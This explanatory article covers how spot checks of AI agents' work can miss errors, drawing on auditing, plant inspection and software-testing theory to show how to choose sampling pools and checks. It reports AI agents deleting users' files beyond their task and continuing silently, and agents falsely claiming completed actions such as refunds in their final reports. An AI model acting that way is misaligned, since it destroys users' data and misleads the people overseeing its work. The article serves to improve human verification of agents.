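# Why spot checks of AI agents' work miss errors, and how to choose checks that can reveal them

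## What a spot check can and cannot establish

In a spot check, someone inspects a small part of a piece of work to judge the whole. Auditors test some of the transactions behind a company's accounts, and border inspectors open some of the boxes in a shipment of fruit. People now check the work of AI agents in much the same way. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or calling software tools.

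Users tend to give an agent a short instruction and leave the rest open. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent then plans the work, chooses the actions and decides how to report on them. Reading everything it did is rarely practical. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied runs of up to 200 steps and argues that people cannot read such runs in full at the rate agents now produce them. So the reviewer checks some of the work and hopes the rest is like it.

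A spot check can miss an error in two ways. The sample may leave out the error, or the check may be unable to reveal it, however many cases the reviewer inspects. One of the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected illustrates both. An agent reported that it had finished a change across 15 files, but the user later discovered that in one file the function was there and nothing called it. A reviewer who opened three or four of the files would probably have missed the bad one, and even a reviewer who opened it would have missed the error if they only checked that the function was there.

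### Silent destructive errors

A silent destructive error loses or damages something of value without any alarm, crash or admission by the agent. Many destructive errors are not silent. *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something"), a September 2026 InternetUA article, describes a developer who asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to test some fixes on copies of files and leave the originals alone. While clearing out the test area, the agent followed 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files, and it deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. It then sent the developer a message to stop and read because it had broken something, so the developer found out without a spot check.

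Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and carried on. The agent finished the build, and the benchmark's automatic check scored the run as solved.

Cases like this seem to be uncommon. A safety audit of the 2,518 runs in the study flagged 65 unsafe actions, though the two AI judges behind the audit differed most on this kind of call. But the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of the 65 cases, and 75% of the actions were irreversible. A reviewer who spot-checks only the end of a failed run will usually see nothing wrong, because the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

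The agent's own report is weak evidence too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with database records in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those their closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, that had not happened. These false claims appeared in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could verify the result independently. The contrast suggests that independent verification helps, though Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more settings like telecom.

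The best evidence of what the damage looks like comes from a document-editing experiment. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave language models an editing task and then the reverse task, so that any difference from the original document was damage. After 20 such edits, the best models of spring 2026 had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Newer models may well do better, since scores within one model family had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. For spot checks, the pattern of the damage matters more than the average. Models got through some rounds almost perfectly and then lost a large chunk of the document in a single round. These infrequent large losses, rather than an accumulation of small errors, explained about 80% of the total damage.

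Laban and colleagues also distinguished deletion, where an element is missing, from corruption, where it is present but wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted elements, while the strongest mostly corrupted them. The two errors call for different checks, because a reviewer can't inspect a missing element and may look at a corrupted one without noticing that it is wrong.

Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to read short scenarios and rate the failures in them. Participants rated the failures they considered more severe as harder to notice. These ratings are impressions, mostly from people who work in software or research, and don't measure what anyone actually caught. If they are even roughly right, a casual look will tend to turn up the milder errors.

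### The customer records

The following example is invented, and simple enough to follow from start to finish.

An agent moves 100,000 customer records from an old system to a new one. It loses 400 of them, all among the 2,000 customers whose names contain characters the new system handles badly. It also gives 300 other customers phone numbers that look valid but belong to other people. Then it reports success. A reviewer picks 200 records at random from the new system, reads each one and finds nothing wrong.

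The reviewer drew a random sample large enough to take up most of an afternoon and, we can assume, read every line. The check can still miss errors because of two choices the reviewer may not have noticed making: where to draw the records from and what to judge them by.

A reviewer draws a sample from a pool of items, which statisticians call the "sampling frame". Here the pool is the records in the new system. That is a natural choice because the agent produced the new system, but the pool doesn't include any records that were lost. Auditors know this problem well and have a rule about omitted items.

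An oracle, a term from software testing, is whatever decides whether an observed result is right. It can be an answer key, a rule, a comparison, a person or an AI model. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the term with a small program that decides whether a year is a leap year. A tester enters 1900 and the program returns "false". That is correct, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but the tester has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the program's answer. This is easy for leap years, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

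In the customer example, the oracle is the reviewer's own idea of what a proper record looks like. The reviewer can use it to catch a garbled name or an empty address field, but not to tell whether a phone number belongs to the customer, since a stranger's number looks just as valid. If the reviewer compared each of the same 200 records with its old version, the old record would be the oracle, and a wrong number would be obvious.

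### The conditions for detection

For a spot check to expose an error, five things have to happen in order:

1. The pool contains items that the error affects.
2. The reviewer picks at least one of those items.
3. The fault activates, meaning that on the case examined the faulty step produces a state that differs from the correct one.
4. The difference reaches what the reviewer observes.
5. The reviewer, or whatever else serves as the oracle, recognises it as wrong.

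Conditions 1 and 2 concern sampling. The other three adapt the RIPR model from software testing (reachability, infection, propagation and revealability). *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) outlines its four requirements: the test must reach the faulty line of code, the fault must put the program into a wrong internal state, that wrong state must spread to the final state, and the tester must be able to observe the part that is wrong. An older version of the model had only the first three. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) gives the reason for adding the fourth: most of the final state may be wrong, but the test still passes if the oracle checks only the correct parts. Similarly, a reviewer whose screen displays only names and email addresses would miss every wrong phone number in the database.

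The spot check misses the two errors in the example for different reasons. The lost records fail the first condition, so the other four don't matter. The wrong phone numbers are in the pool, and the reviewer may or may not have picked one. If the reviewer did pick one, the number was on the screen, and the check failed at the fifth condition.

Unlike the others, activation is an obstacle mainly when the check consists of running the agent's procedure again. A reviewer who reads finished records is looking at them after any damage has been done. But if the reviewer reruns the transfer on a handful of test customers with plain English names, the step that loses records will handle those names correctly, and the check won't reveal the fault.

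### Small samples and blind checks

All of this fits into one product. For a single item drawn at random from the pool, and for one kind of error:

*chance of detection = share of the pool affected × reveal rate*

The reveal rate is the chance that the check shows the error once the reviewer has picked an affected item, so it covers conditions 3 to 5. The share affected covers condition 1. Condition 2, that the reviewer happens to pick an affected item, is the only one that a larger sample makes more likely. If the share affected or the reveal rate is zero, the check cannot expose the error, however large the sample.

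A small sample might miss an error, but a blind check will always miss it, however large the sample. The reviewer in the example could read every record in the new system without finding any of the 400 lost customers, because those customers have no records there. The reviewer would see all 300 wrong numbers but could not tell they were wrong from the records alone.

A check can be unable to reveal one kind of error yet good at revealing another, so changing it to catch one kind may do nothing for the next. Looking up each sampled customer in the old system raises the reveal rate for wrong phone numbers from zero to nearly one. The only remaining worry about those errors is whether 200 records are enough, and checking more would help. The same lookup can't reveal lost records, because the sample comes from the new system and includes only customers whose records survived the move.

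The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the US, makes a similar distinction in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Sampling risk is the possibility that the sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than the full set would have, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk is everything else, including choosing a procedure that does not suit the purpose and failing to recognise a misstatement in a document the auditor has read. *AS 2315* states that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss the problem. Nonsampling risk includes both checks that cannot reveal a given kind of error and reviewers who catch most errors of that kind but not all.

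Plant inspectors have another name for the reveal rate. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) standard for inspecting shipments, defines the "efficacy of detection" as the probability that inspecting an infested unit will detect the pest. Inspectors should not generally assume that it is 100%, and the standard uses 80% in its illustration. It lists human error and latent infection, where a diseased plant has no symptoms yet, among the reasons. Inspecting a plant with no visible symptoms by eye alone is a blind check in the strict sense, and looking at more plants in the same condition will not help.

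A reveal rate is hardly ever exactly zero in practice. The reviewer might happen to know one of the 300 customers, or wonder why someone in Leeds has a Cornish number, so a larger sample does help a little. But looking up each number in the old system is a better use of the reviewer's time, because it would show for certain whether the number is right. It makes sense to ask about the reveal rate before asking about the sample size, though people often do the reverse.

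The PCAOB holds that adequate planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That may be right for an audit firm with trained staff and established procedures, but such planning and supervision are a lot to expect of someone who has handed a task to an agent. Laban and colleagues observe that people who delegate work may lack the time or expertise to review it.

The 200 clean records are evidence that defects a reader can see, such as garbled names or empty fields, are not widespread among the records that made it into the new system. A clean sample can support the belief that a defect is rarer than some level, which depends on the sample size, but as IPPC stresses for pests, it cannot prove that there are none. The 200 records are no evidence about the lost customers or the wrong phone numbers, because the reviewer would have found nothing wrong whether or not the agent had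 made those errors.

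## Sampling from the wrong pool: deletions, omissions and side effects

In the customer example, the new system holds 99,600 records, and none of them belongs to the 400 lost customers. A reviewer who samples from the new system therefore cannot draw a lost customer's record, whether they sample 200 records or 20,000.

Suppose the reviewer instead draws 200 names from the old system and looks each one up in the new one. The error affects 0.4% of this pool, so the sample has about a 55% chance of including at least one lost customer. A larger sample now helps, and with 1,000 names the chance rises to about 98%. A reviewer who suspected that unusual names had caused trouble could also sample separately from the 2,000 customers who have them, one in five of whom is missing from the new system.

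Sampling what remains also makes the transfer look better than it was. A careful reviewer might think of the unusual names and check some records in the new system that have them. All 1,600 such records are there because the transfer happened to work for those customers. The reviewer would see that the accented letters were correct and might conclude that the new system handles them well.

### What auditors do about omitted items

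Auditors face the same problem when a company leaves something out of its accounts. In paragraph .17 of *AS 2315*, the PCAOB tells them that they can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and that they should sample from a source that includes the omitted items. If a company shipped goods but never recorded the sale, the shipping documents still show the shipment, so the auditor samples those and looks for the matching sales in the ledger. For unrecorded debts, the auditor can sample later payments. A company that leaves a bill out of its December accounts will usually still pay it in January, so the auditor can take a sample of January's payments and check whether the December accounts included each debt.

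Drawing a sample from the wrong pool is a nonsampling risk, because testing every item in that pool would lead to the same conclusion.

Paragraph .11 has an example from auditing. Auditors often ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe, but confirming the recorded debts "cannot be relied on to reveal" unrecorded ones. That wording is in force in early December 2026, but an amended version of paragraph .11 takes effect on 15 December, so anyone quoting the example should check the new text. The amendment does not cover paragraph .17.

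The PCAOB also has auditors project the errors in a sample only onto the items from which they drew it. For the customer records, those items are the 99,600 surviving records, not the 100,000 the agent was supposed to move.

### The two directions of testing

Auditors "vouch" when they start from a record and look for the evidence behind it. This finds entries that should not be there, such as a recorded sale with no shipment. They "trace" when they start from the evidence and look for the record. This finds omissions, such as a shipment with no recorded sale. Both methods may use the same documents and the same comparison, but the starting point determines which errors the sample can include.

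Checking customer records from the new system against the old one would expose wrong phone numbers and any customers the agent had invented. Checking records from the old system against the new one would expose the lost customers and also wrong phone numbers, because the reviewer sees both versions of each record, but it would not expose invented customers. For a transfer like this, a reviewer with time for only one direction should probably start from the old system.

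Both checks can miss duplicates. If the agent copied a customer's record twice, each copy matches a record in the old system, and that old record has a match in the new one. To catch this, the reviewer has to look for every match instead of stopping at the first, or compare the number of records in the two systems.

If a reviewer can't find a sampled customer, assumes a typing mistake and picks another, the sample again contains only customers whose records still exist. The PCAOB has a rule for sampled items that an auditor can't examine, for example because the paperwork is missing. The auditor asks whether treating those items as wrong would change the conclusion and, if it would, considers other ways to get the evidence. A reviewer can do the same with a customer who can't be found.

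### Four pools for checking an agent's work

| Pool | Errors it can include | What it cannot contain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's output | Wrong values, invented items, duplicates | Items the agent deleted or never created; damage elsewhere |
| The original input | Items the agent lost or altered | Items the agent added; damage to anything outside the input |
| The action log | Deletions, repeated actions, actions nobody asked for | Steps the agent skipped; effects the log does not record |
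| The difference between the states before and after | Anything added, removed or changed in the places compared | Work the agent failed to do; changes in other places; changes undone before the second state |

Most people sample the output because that is what they asked for. Sampling the original input as well often takes little extra work, but the reviewer needs a copy that the agent could not change. A migration usually leaves the old system in place for a while, but when an agent edits files directly, the original is lost unless someone saved a copy first.

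The action log lists the commands the agent ran, and a random sample of it can miss the one command that did all the damage. If an agent ran 300 commands and one of them emptied a folder, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 1 in 15 chance of seeing it. Searching the whole log for commands that delete, move or overwrite would work better than sampling, though it depends on the reviewer recognising those commands.

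*Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes how Google's coding agent Antigravity ran a short script to edit about 54 files. The script opened each file for writing before reading it, which emptied the file. In the log this looks like an ordinary edit, so a reader could easily miss it. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the script and so was no evidence about the files afterwards. The user's version-control tool, which compares files with a saved version, showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines.

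### Comparing the states before and after

The reviewer, or a program, saves the state of everything the agent could affect before and after the agent works, then matches the items in the two copies by a stable identifier, such as a customer number or a file path. Items that appear only in the first copy were deleted, items that appear only in the second were added, and items whose contents differ were changed.

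Several benchmarks measure damage this way. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a program saves the complete final database before the test environment is wiped, matches rows by unique identifier and allows for columns that change on their own. *LegacyWorld* (2026) applies the method to old desktop software, using lists of files and hashes, short fingerprints that change when a file's contents change. In its patient-record tasks, a run passes only if the intended rows or fields changed and nothing else in the monitored data did.

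The comparison can also include access permissions, settings and rules about how long the database keeps records, as the scoring in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) does. Changes to these are easy to overlook. If an agent shortens the retention period, no record is missing on the day of the check, but the database may delete some the following week.

The reviewer still has to judge a list of differences against what the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "collateral damage" for changes that an agent makes during ordinary work without the user's authorization. Each of the benchmark's 201 tasks therefore has to specify which objects and fields the agent may change and whether it may notify anyone. Hardly any real users write such a list. For deletions, not having one often doesn't matter, because most tasks should remove little or nothing,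 and the reviewer can read the whole list of removed items without sampling.

Even a complete before-and-after difference omits work the agent failed to do. A file that the agent should have edited and didn't is the same in both copies. Similarly, the new customer system was empty before the transfer and held 99,600 records afterwards, so its difference consists of 99,600 additions. The lost customers are not among them because their records were never copied, and the old system shows no difference because nothing in it changed. Comparing one place at two times reveals deletions, but to find records that were never copied, the reviewer has to compare the source with the destination.

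An agent can cause harm without changing the stored data, for example by reading confidential records and repeating them in its answer. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* was meant to include a measure of such leaks, but the measure was never implemented in the scoring program. Reviewers can also miss emails and payments that leave the system unless they compare the outbox or payment ledger as well as the database.

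### How AppWorld tests for side effects

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. According to *ProST* (2025), it has nine apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, and 750 tasks. When an agent finishes, a program checks the final state of the databases against several hand-written conditions.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes the tests for one task, in which the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, which should catch an agent that also deleted an email. They also check that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing payment requests. Then they match each new request, by recipient, to the expected amount.

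A correct run must make the requested change (the "postcondition") and leave everything else alone (the "frame condition"). AppWorld's tests reliably caught postcondition failures. When Abrich altered correct solutions by leaving out some of the work or putting in a wrong value, the tests rejected all 168 runs.

To test the frame condition, Abrich repeated the last write in correct solutions to 48 tasks. In most tasks this added nothing to the database, but in six, built from two of the audit's 16 templates, it created a duplicate that the tests accepted. The tests did not count the new records, and in the dinner task two requests to the same coworker both matched the one expected entry. The customer records example had the same duplicate problem. Once Abrich added a count, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed all six correct runs.

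Agents sometimes repeat a write even when no one has planted the error. In 29 of 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, the agent made the same call twice, and six of those 29 runs ended with two identical requests. All 29 failed the tests, so none was wrongly marked as a pass.

Abrich chose the edits after reading the test code, so the results don't show how often the tests miss side effects in general. The only side effect Abrich planted in AppWorld was also a single kind, a repeated write. In an earlier run, an agent caused another kind when it added songs to a queue as asked and also started playing music. That run passed both the original tests and the improved ones. Counting new records helps with duplicates, but someone has to think of each further side effect before writing a test for it.

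In WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, a script detects changes to form fields that are not part of the task. It stores what it finds in the web page, so the finding is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When the checking program ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field, even though the extra value was in the saved record.

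The alternative is to compare the whole final state with a correct one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business tasks, which catches duplicates and changes to unrelated objects without a separate test for each. This requires someone to prepare the correct final state in advance. A benchmark designer can do that, but a reviewer of real work usually has only the earlier state and some idea of what should have changed.

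### Three deletions that people noticed

Three reported incidents show how far from its task an agent can do damage. In each, an agent destroyed files during routine work and someone soon found out, so the incidents don't show how often such losses go unnoticed. The evidence is also largely the users' own accounts. The reports do not discuss what a check limited to the requested output would have shown, so the answers given here are inferred from the reported facts.

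The first case is from September 2026, when Claude Code followed pointers and deleted more than 48,000 of a developer's files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relies on the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. The agent's overall job was to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent completed most of its tasks successfully and went wrong while rebuilding a testing environment.

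A reviewer who looked only at the completed repairs might well have approved them, if those files had survived. Opening the project folder would probably have revealed the loss, because so much was missing. If the same mistake had removed 48 files from a rarely used folder, I would not expect a look at the repairs to reveal it. A before-and-after comparison would have, but only if a "before" copy had been kept somewhere safe. The incident also wrecked the project's Git repository, where the developer kept earlier versions of the files, and that history could not be recovered.

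In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus, and that Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) adds that Claude admitted the deletion before Baude noticed it and had failed to change the notes.

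Anyone who opened the notes to check the page numbers would have found them unchanged or missing, and known that the task had failed. But they would have had no reason to open the syllabus, because Baude had not asked for any change to it. If the agent had renumbered the notes correctly and deleted only the syllabus, the notes would have passed the check.

The third case, from July 2025, involved Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, quoting Mashable, reports that product manager Anuraag Gupta had asked it to move some files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create a folder failed, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and the moves that followed reportedly overwrote all but one of the files. This probably happened because moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead.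 Each file would then have taken the missing folder's name and replaced the one before it.

In this case, checking the requested output would have caught the error, because the output was supposed to be a folder full of files and the folder didn't exist. Checking the log would have been less reliable, because a reviewer who missed the failure of the first command would have seen only the series of moves Gupta had requested. A reviewer who opened the one remaining file might have found nothing wrong with it.

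## How an error reaches, or fails to reach, what the reviewer sees

A reviewer can draw from the right pool, pick a case that the faulty step handled, and still see nothing wrong. The step may have happened to give the right result. It may also have given a wrong result that a later step hid, or that the reviewer missed because they were looking at something else. Programmers have the same problem with tests, because a program can run a faulty line many times and still pass every test.

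*PIE* (Voas, 1992) presents a way to estimate the probability that a given part of a program runs (execution), that it affects the program's data (infection, here the same as activation), and that the affected data changes the output (propagation). The name lists these steps in reverse order. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) traces the underlying idea to work by Morell and by Offutt and colleagues. Ammann and Offutt later presented the same three conditions as the first three parts of what is now the RIPR model, and Li and Offutt added the fourth, revealability.

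### The four steps

Du and colleagues explain the model with a small subscription program. A customer has 10 in their wallet. The program takes a monthly fee of 10, marks the membership as active and then checks for debt. If the wallet balance is below zero, it marks the membership as inactive. The faulty version does this if the balance is zero or below.

1. **Reachability.** The program reaches the debt condition every time it charges someone.
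2. **Infection, or activation.** The wallet now holds exactly zero, so the faulty version wrongly cancels the membership. If the customer had started with 25, both versions would have left the membership active.
3. **Propagation.** The membership is still inactive when the program finishes, so the tester could observe the error.
4. **Revealability.** The test confirms only that the charge went through and that the wallet is empty. Both are true, so the test passes, and the customer has paid for a membership they don't have.

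### A fault small enough to work by hand

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a two-step program that takes a positive number. The correct version adds 2 and returns the remainder after dividing by 4. The faulty version multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2.

| Input | After the first step (correct / faulty) | Answer (correct / faulty) | Result |
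|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | Not activated |
| 5 | 7 / 15 | 3 / 3 | Activated, then masked |
| 4 | 6 / 12 | 2 / 0 | Revealed |

With an input of 1, the wrong operation gives the right number, so the run contains no error. With an input of 5, the state is wrong after the first step, but the final answer is still right because 7 and 15 both leave a remainder of 3. Of these inputs, only 4 produces a wrong answer.

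The same pattern holds for every positive whole number. Odd inputs give the right answer and even inputs give a wrong one. A tester could try 1,000 odd numbers without exposing the fault, but any even number would expose it.

The chance that a randomly chosen case exposes a fault is the product of the four steps, each conditional on the one before (the vertical bar means "given"):

*P(detected) = P(reached) × P(activated | reached) × P(propagated | activated) × P(revealed | propagated)*

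Suppose the tester picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. The faulty step always runs, so the first factor is 1. It produces a wrong state for every input except 1, which makes the second factor 0.99. Of those 99 inputs, the 50 even ones lead to a wrong answer, so the third factor is 50/99, or about 0.505. If the tester knows the right answers, the last factor is 1 and the product is 0.5.

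Any remainder after dividing by 4 must be between 0 and 3. If the tester checks only that the answer is in that range, the last factor is zero, and so is the whole product. The reveal rate is the product of the last three factors, so it is also zero, and the check is blind even though half of all inputs give a wrong answer.

In a real program, nobody knows these probabilities in advance. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, describe how to estimate them without knowing of any actual fault. To estimate activation, the tester makes a small change to one line and counts how often the program's data right after that line differs from the original's, which is 345 of 1,000 executions in their illustration. To estimate propagation, the tester pauses the program after a line, puts a random value into one variable, lets the program continue and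 counts how often the output changes, say 3 times in 10. If both figures belonged to the same line, a fault there would affect the output in about 10% of the runs that reached it. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted changes resemble real mistakes, and a random value may spread differently from the value a real mistake would leave.

### Right answers from wrong computations

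When a program runs a faulty step and still gives the right output, testers call it coincidental correctness. Inputs 1 and 5 in the table are both examples. Failed error propagation is the narrower case in which the program's state goes wrong but the output is still right, so the term applies to input 5 but not to input 1. Researchers have not always distinguished the two terms, which makes published rates hard to compare.

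*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* counted both kinds in 395 real bugs from six Java libraries. For most of the bugs, students wrote a few lines of code that reported whether a test reached the bug and whether the program's state then went wrong, and two of the researchers validated the code for each bug. Across all the faulty versions, 930 tests failed. Another 35,466 passed although the state had gone wrong, about 38 for every failure, and 56,274 passed after running the faulty code without any effect on the state.

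Much of those totals comes from one library, Closure, which had 89 masked errors for each failing test. Without it, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1, so a test that ran the faulty code was still far more likely to pass than to fail. A passing check is therefore poor evidence that the steps it ran are sound.

### How a calculation hides an error

The error disappeared for an input of 5 because taking a remainder turns many different numbers into the same one. Here 7 and 15 both become 3, so nobody can tell from the answer which one produced it. In *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation* (2014), Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues proposed measuring this loss of information with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

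Patel, Hierons and Clark (2022), in *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability*, give an example with two dice. A program takes two rolls and returns their product. There are 36 equally likely pairs of rolls but only 18 possible products. The entropy of a variable X is

*H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*

where *p(x)* is the probability of each value. This comes to 5.17 bits for the pairs and 4.04 bits for the products, so the multiplication loses 1.13 bits. The name for this loss is "squeeziness". If a fault turned a roll of 1 and 4 into 2 and 2, the product would be 4 either way. A program that returned the two rolls themselves would lose nothing, and the mistake would be in the output for anyone to find.

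Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested the idea on 30 programs with 7,140,000 test cases. On average, error propagation failed in about one test in ten. They tried five measures of information loss, and two of them ranked the cases in almost the same order as the actual rate of failed propagation, with a rank correlation close to 0.95. However, they had complete information about both quantities, which a tester with a new program would lack. Patel and colleagues later used a measure that is easier to compute, the share of entropy lost across a whole program. On 18 C programs, its correlation with failed propagation was just over 0.77. That is weaker, but the measure doesn't require knowing where the fault is.

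Many of the summaries that reviewers like to check lose a lot of information. If an agent deletes one payment of £50 and enters a different £50 payment twice, the total is still right. Rankings and yes-or-no answers lose even more. Voas and Miller recommend that programmers make the parts of a program return more of their internal data, because the extra data may expose a fault that the final result would not. This goes against the usual advice to hide internal data.

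### Why the measured rates differ

Jahangirova and colleagues looked for failed error propagation in 386 real Java bugs from the same Defects4J collection and, to their surprise, found none at first. A test generator produced up to about 1,000 tests for each faulty method (a small named unit of a program), and the researchers compared the faulty and repaired versions point by point as they ran. In 139,010 of 258,372 runs, the fault changed something visible outside the method. In the other 119,362, the internal state never went wrong, so every miss was therefore a failure of activation rather than masking.

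Masking appeared when small planted faults replaced the real ones. In 33,362 of 889,375 runs (just under 4%), the fault corrupted the state inside the method but made no difference outside it.

Errors went unseen even more often when the researchers tested a whole program and looked only at its final output. They ran Closure Compiler, a tool that shortens JavaScript files, on files from popular projects. In 60 of 528 runs (11.4%), the program's internal state went wrong but the output file was right. That percentage could easily have been different, because all 60 runs involved four of the 22 bugs the files triggered, and 41 involved a single bug.

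Much of the difference between the results seems to come from how much code an error passes through before anyone checks for it. In about 35% of the repaired methods, the repair changed the returned value directly or added a condition that ended the method early, so an error there has no later steps in the method to pass through. In a whole program, an error may pass through hundreds of methods, any of which could remove its effect. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* also found that wrong states that vanished had usually gone through longer paths, with more conditions, divisions and remainders, than those that caused a failure. In a smaller experiment on two other programs, all the wrong states that vanished did so after leaving the faulty function.

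Distance also helps explain why one study reported 35,466 masked errors and another reported none for the same bugs. The first study used the libraries' own tests, which in Closure run 734 methods on average. Jahangirova and colleagues, who reported none, generated tests for one method at a time and observed the result as soon as the method finished.

The kind of fault also matters, because a planted change can land in the middle of a long calculation, while real repairs often affect the result directly. The "one in ten" figure from Androutsopoulos and colleagues came from planted faults in C programs, and neither it nor the zero should be used as a rate for agents. Based on their results, Jahangirova and colleagues advise checking intermediate steps when testing a whole system, and that advice seems to apply to agents.

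An error can also last until the end of a test and still go unnoticed. Du and colleagues ran 1.1 million tests on ten Java projects with planted errors. When an error corrupted the program's state, the state was still wrong at the end of the test in 85% to 93% of runs, depending on the project. The test failed in 60% to 95% of those runs in nine projects, but in only 29% in the tenth. The tests that passed could have checked the wrong data, but nobody had written a line to do so.

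### Data agents that get the right answer the wrong way

A data agent answers questions about a database by writing a query, running it and reporting the result. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured how often a correct answer came from a query that did not match the request. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 100 questions from a benchmark that supplies a reference query for each. A program compared the model's queries with the reference queries, including the tables, filters, groupings and calculations they used.

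Under three sets of instructions, the model answered 20, 22 and 24 questions correctly, but its query failed the comparison with the reference query in 11 (55.0%), 13 (59.1%) and 11 (45.8%) of those cases. These numbers are too small to rank the instructions, because the 95% interval for the lowest percentage runs from 25.6% to 67.2%. The comparison also rejects some valid queries because it can't establish that they are equivalent to the reference, so the share of correct answers that came from wrong computations is probably lower. Luck may also account for a larger share of the correct answers from a model that is right only about a fifth of the time than from a stronger model.

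In the study's example, an analyst asks an agent which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts, and the agent fails to exclude them. If there were no trial accounts that quarter, the omission has no effect and the fault is not activated. If there were some, they might lower the average from £90 to £80 in the North and from £60 to £55 in the South. Both averages are then wrong, but the North still comes first, so the ranking masks the error.

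The missing filter can change the result only in a quarter with trial accounts, so the reviewer has to try such a quarter to find the error from the results. In the other case, the reviewer can use the same quarter and check the averages as well as the name of the region. Reading the query would reveal the error in both cases, because the filter is missing whether or not its absence changed the result. Dutta and Moharir suggest that agents record the tables, filters and calculations they intend to use, so that someone can compare them with the request.

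An answer that is right by luck does no damage by itself, but a reviewer who checks a few of them may decide that the method works and let the agent run the same query on next quarter's data.

### Tools that return wrong data without an error

An agent can also write a reasonable request and get back the wrong data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports a test of 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. The researchers sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven APIs responded to at least one of these mistakes with a success code and data that did not answer the request. Ten of those ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large.

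To see what agents do with such data, the researchers built a catalogue of 400 records and planted faults in its server. Seven openly available models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. When every request was sent twice, the count was still wrong in 74.4% of such runs, because the fault happened again. A reviewer who reran the agent's query would get the same wrong number and would probably take it as confirmation.

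In these runs, the error is in the output the reviewer sees, but the response is well formed and self-consistent, so nothing in it shows that the count is wrong. An AI judge that saw only the response didn't help much. Even when the judge could block answers, 70.8% of answers were still wrong.

The researchers had more success with extra queries whose results must fit together. For a catalogue of tissue samples, for example:

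*N(liver and human) + N(liver and not human) = N(liver)*

If there are 120 liver samples and 30 of them are human, the correct counts are 30 human and 90 non-human. An API that ignores the species filter returns 120 for both, so the counts add up to 240 instead of 120. When software around the agent checked that the two counts added up to the total and withheld any that failed, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. The agents mostly reported that they could not determine the count, which left the user without one, and the share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. That trade is acceptable if a wrong count would do harm.

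The extra queries can fail in the same way as the original. After settling on the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six more kinds of fault, and the share of wrong answers on these fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. In one of the six, the API matched word stems instead of whole words. The counts still added up, so the test flagged none of the 36 tasks, although 32 of the answers were wrong.

### Choosing a new case or a wider view

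| Where the error stops | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty step doesn't run | No sampled order includes a refund, and the fault is in the refund step | A new case: an order with a refund |
| The step runs but does no harm | A transfer rerun on customers with plain English names | A new case: a name with accented letters |
| A later step hides the difference | A deleted payment and a duplicate one cancel out in a total | A wider view: the individual payments |
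| The reviewer looks at another part | The wallet is right but the membership is cancelled | A wider view: the membership status |
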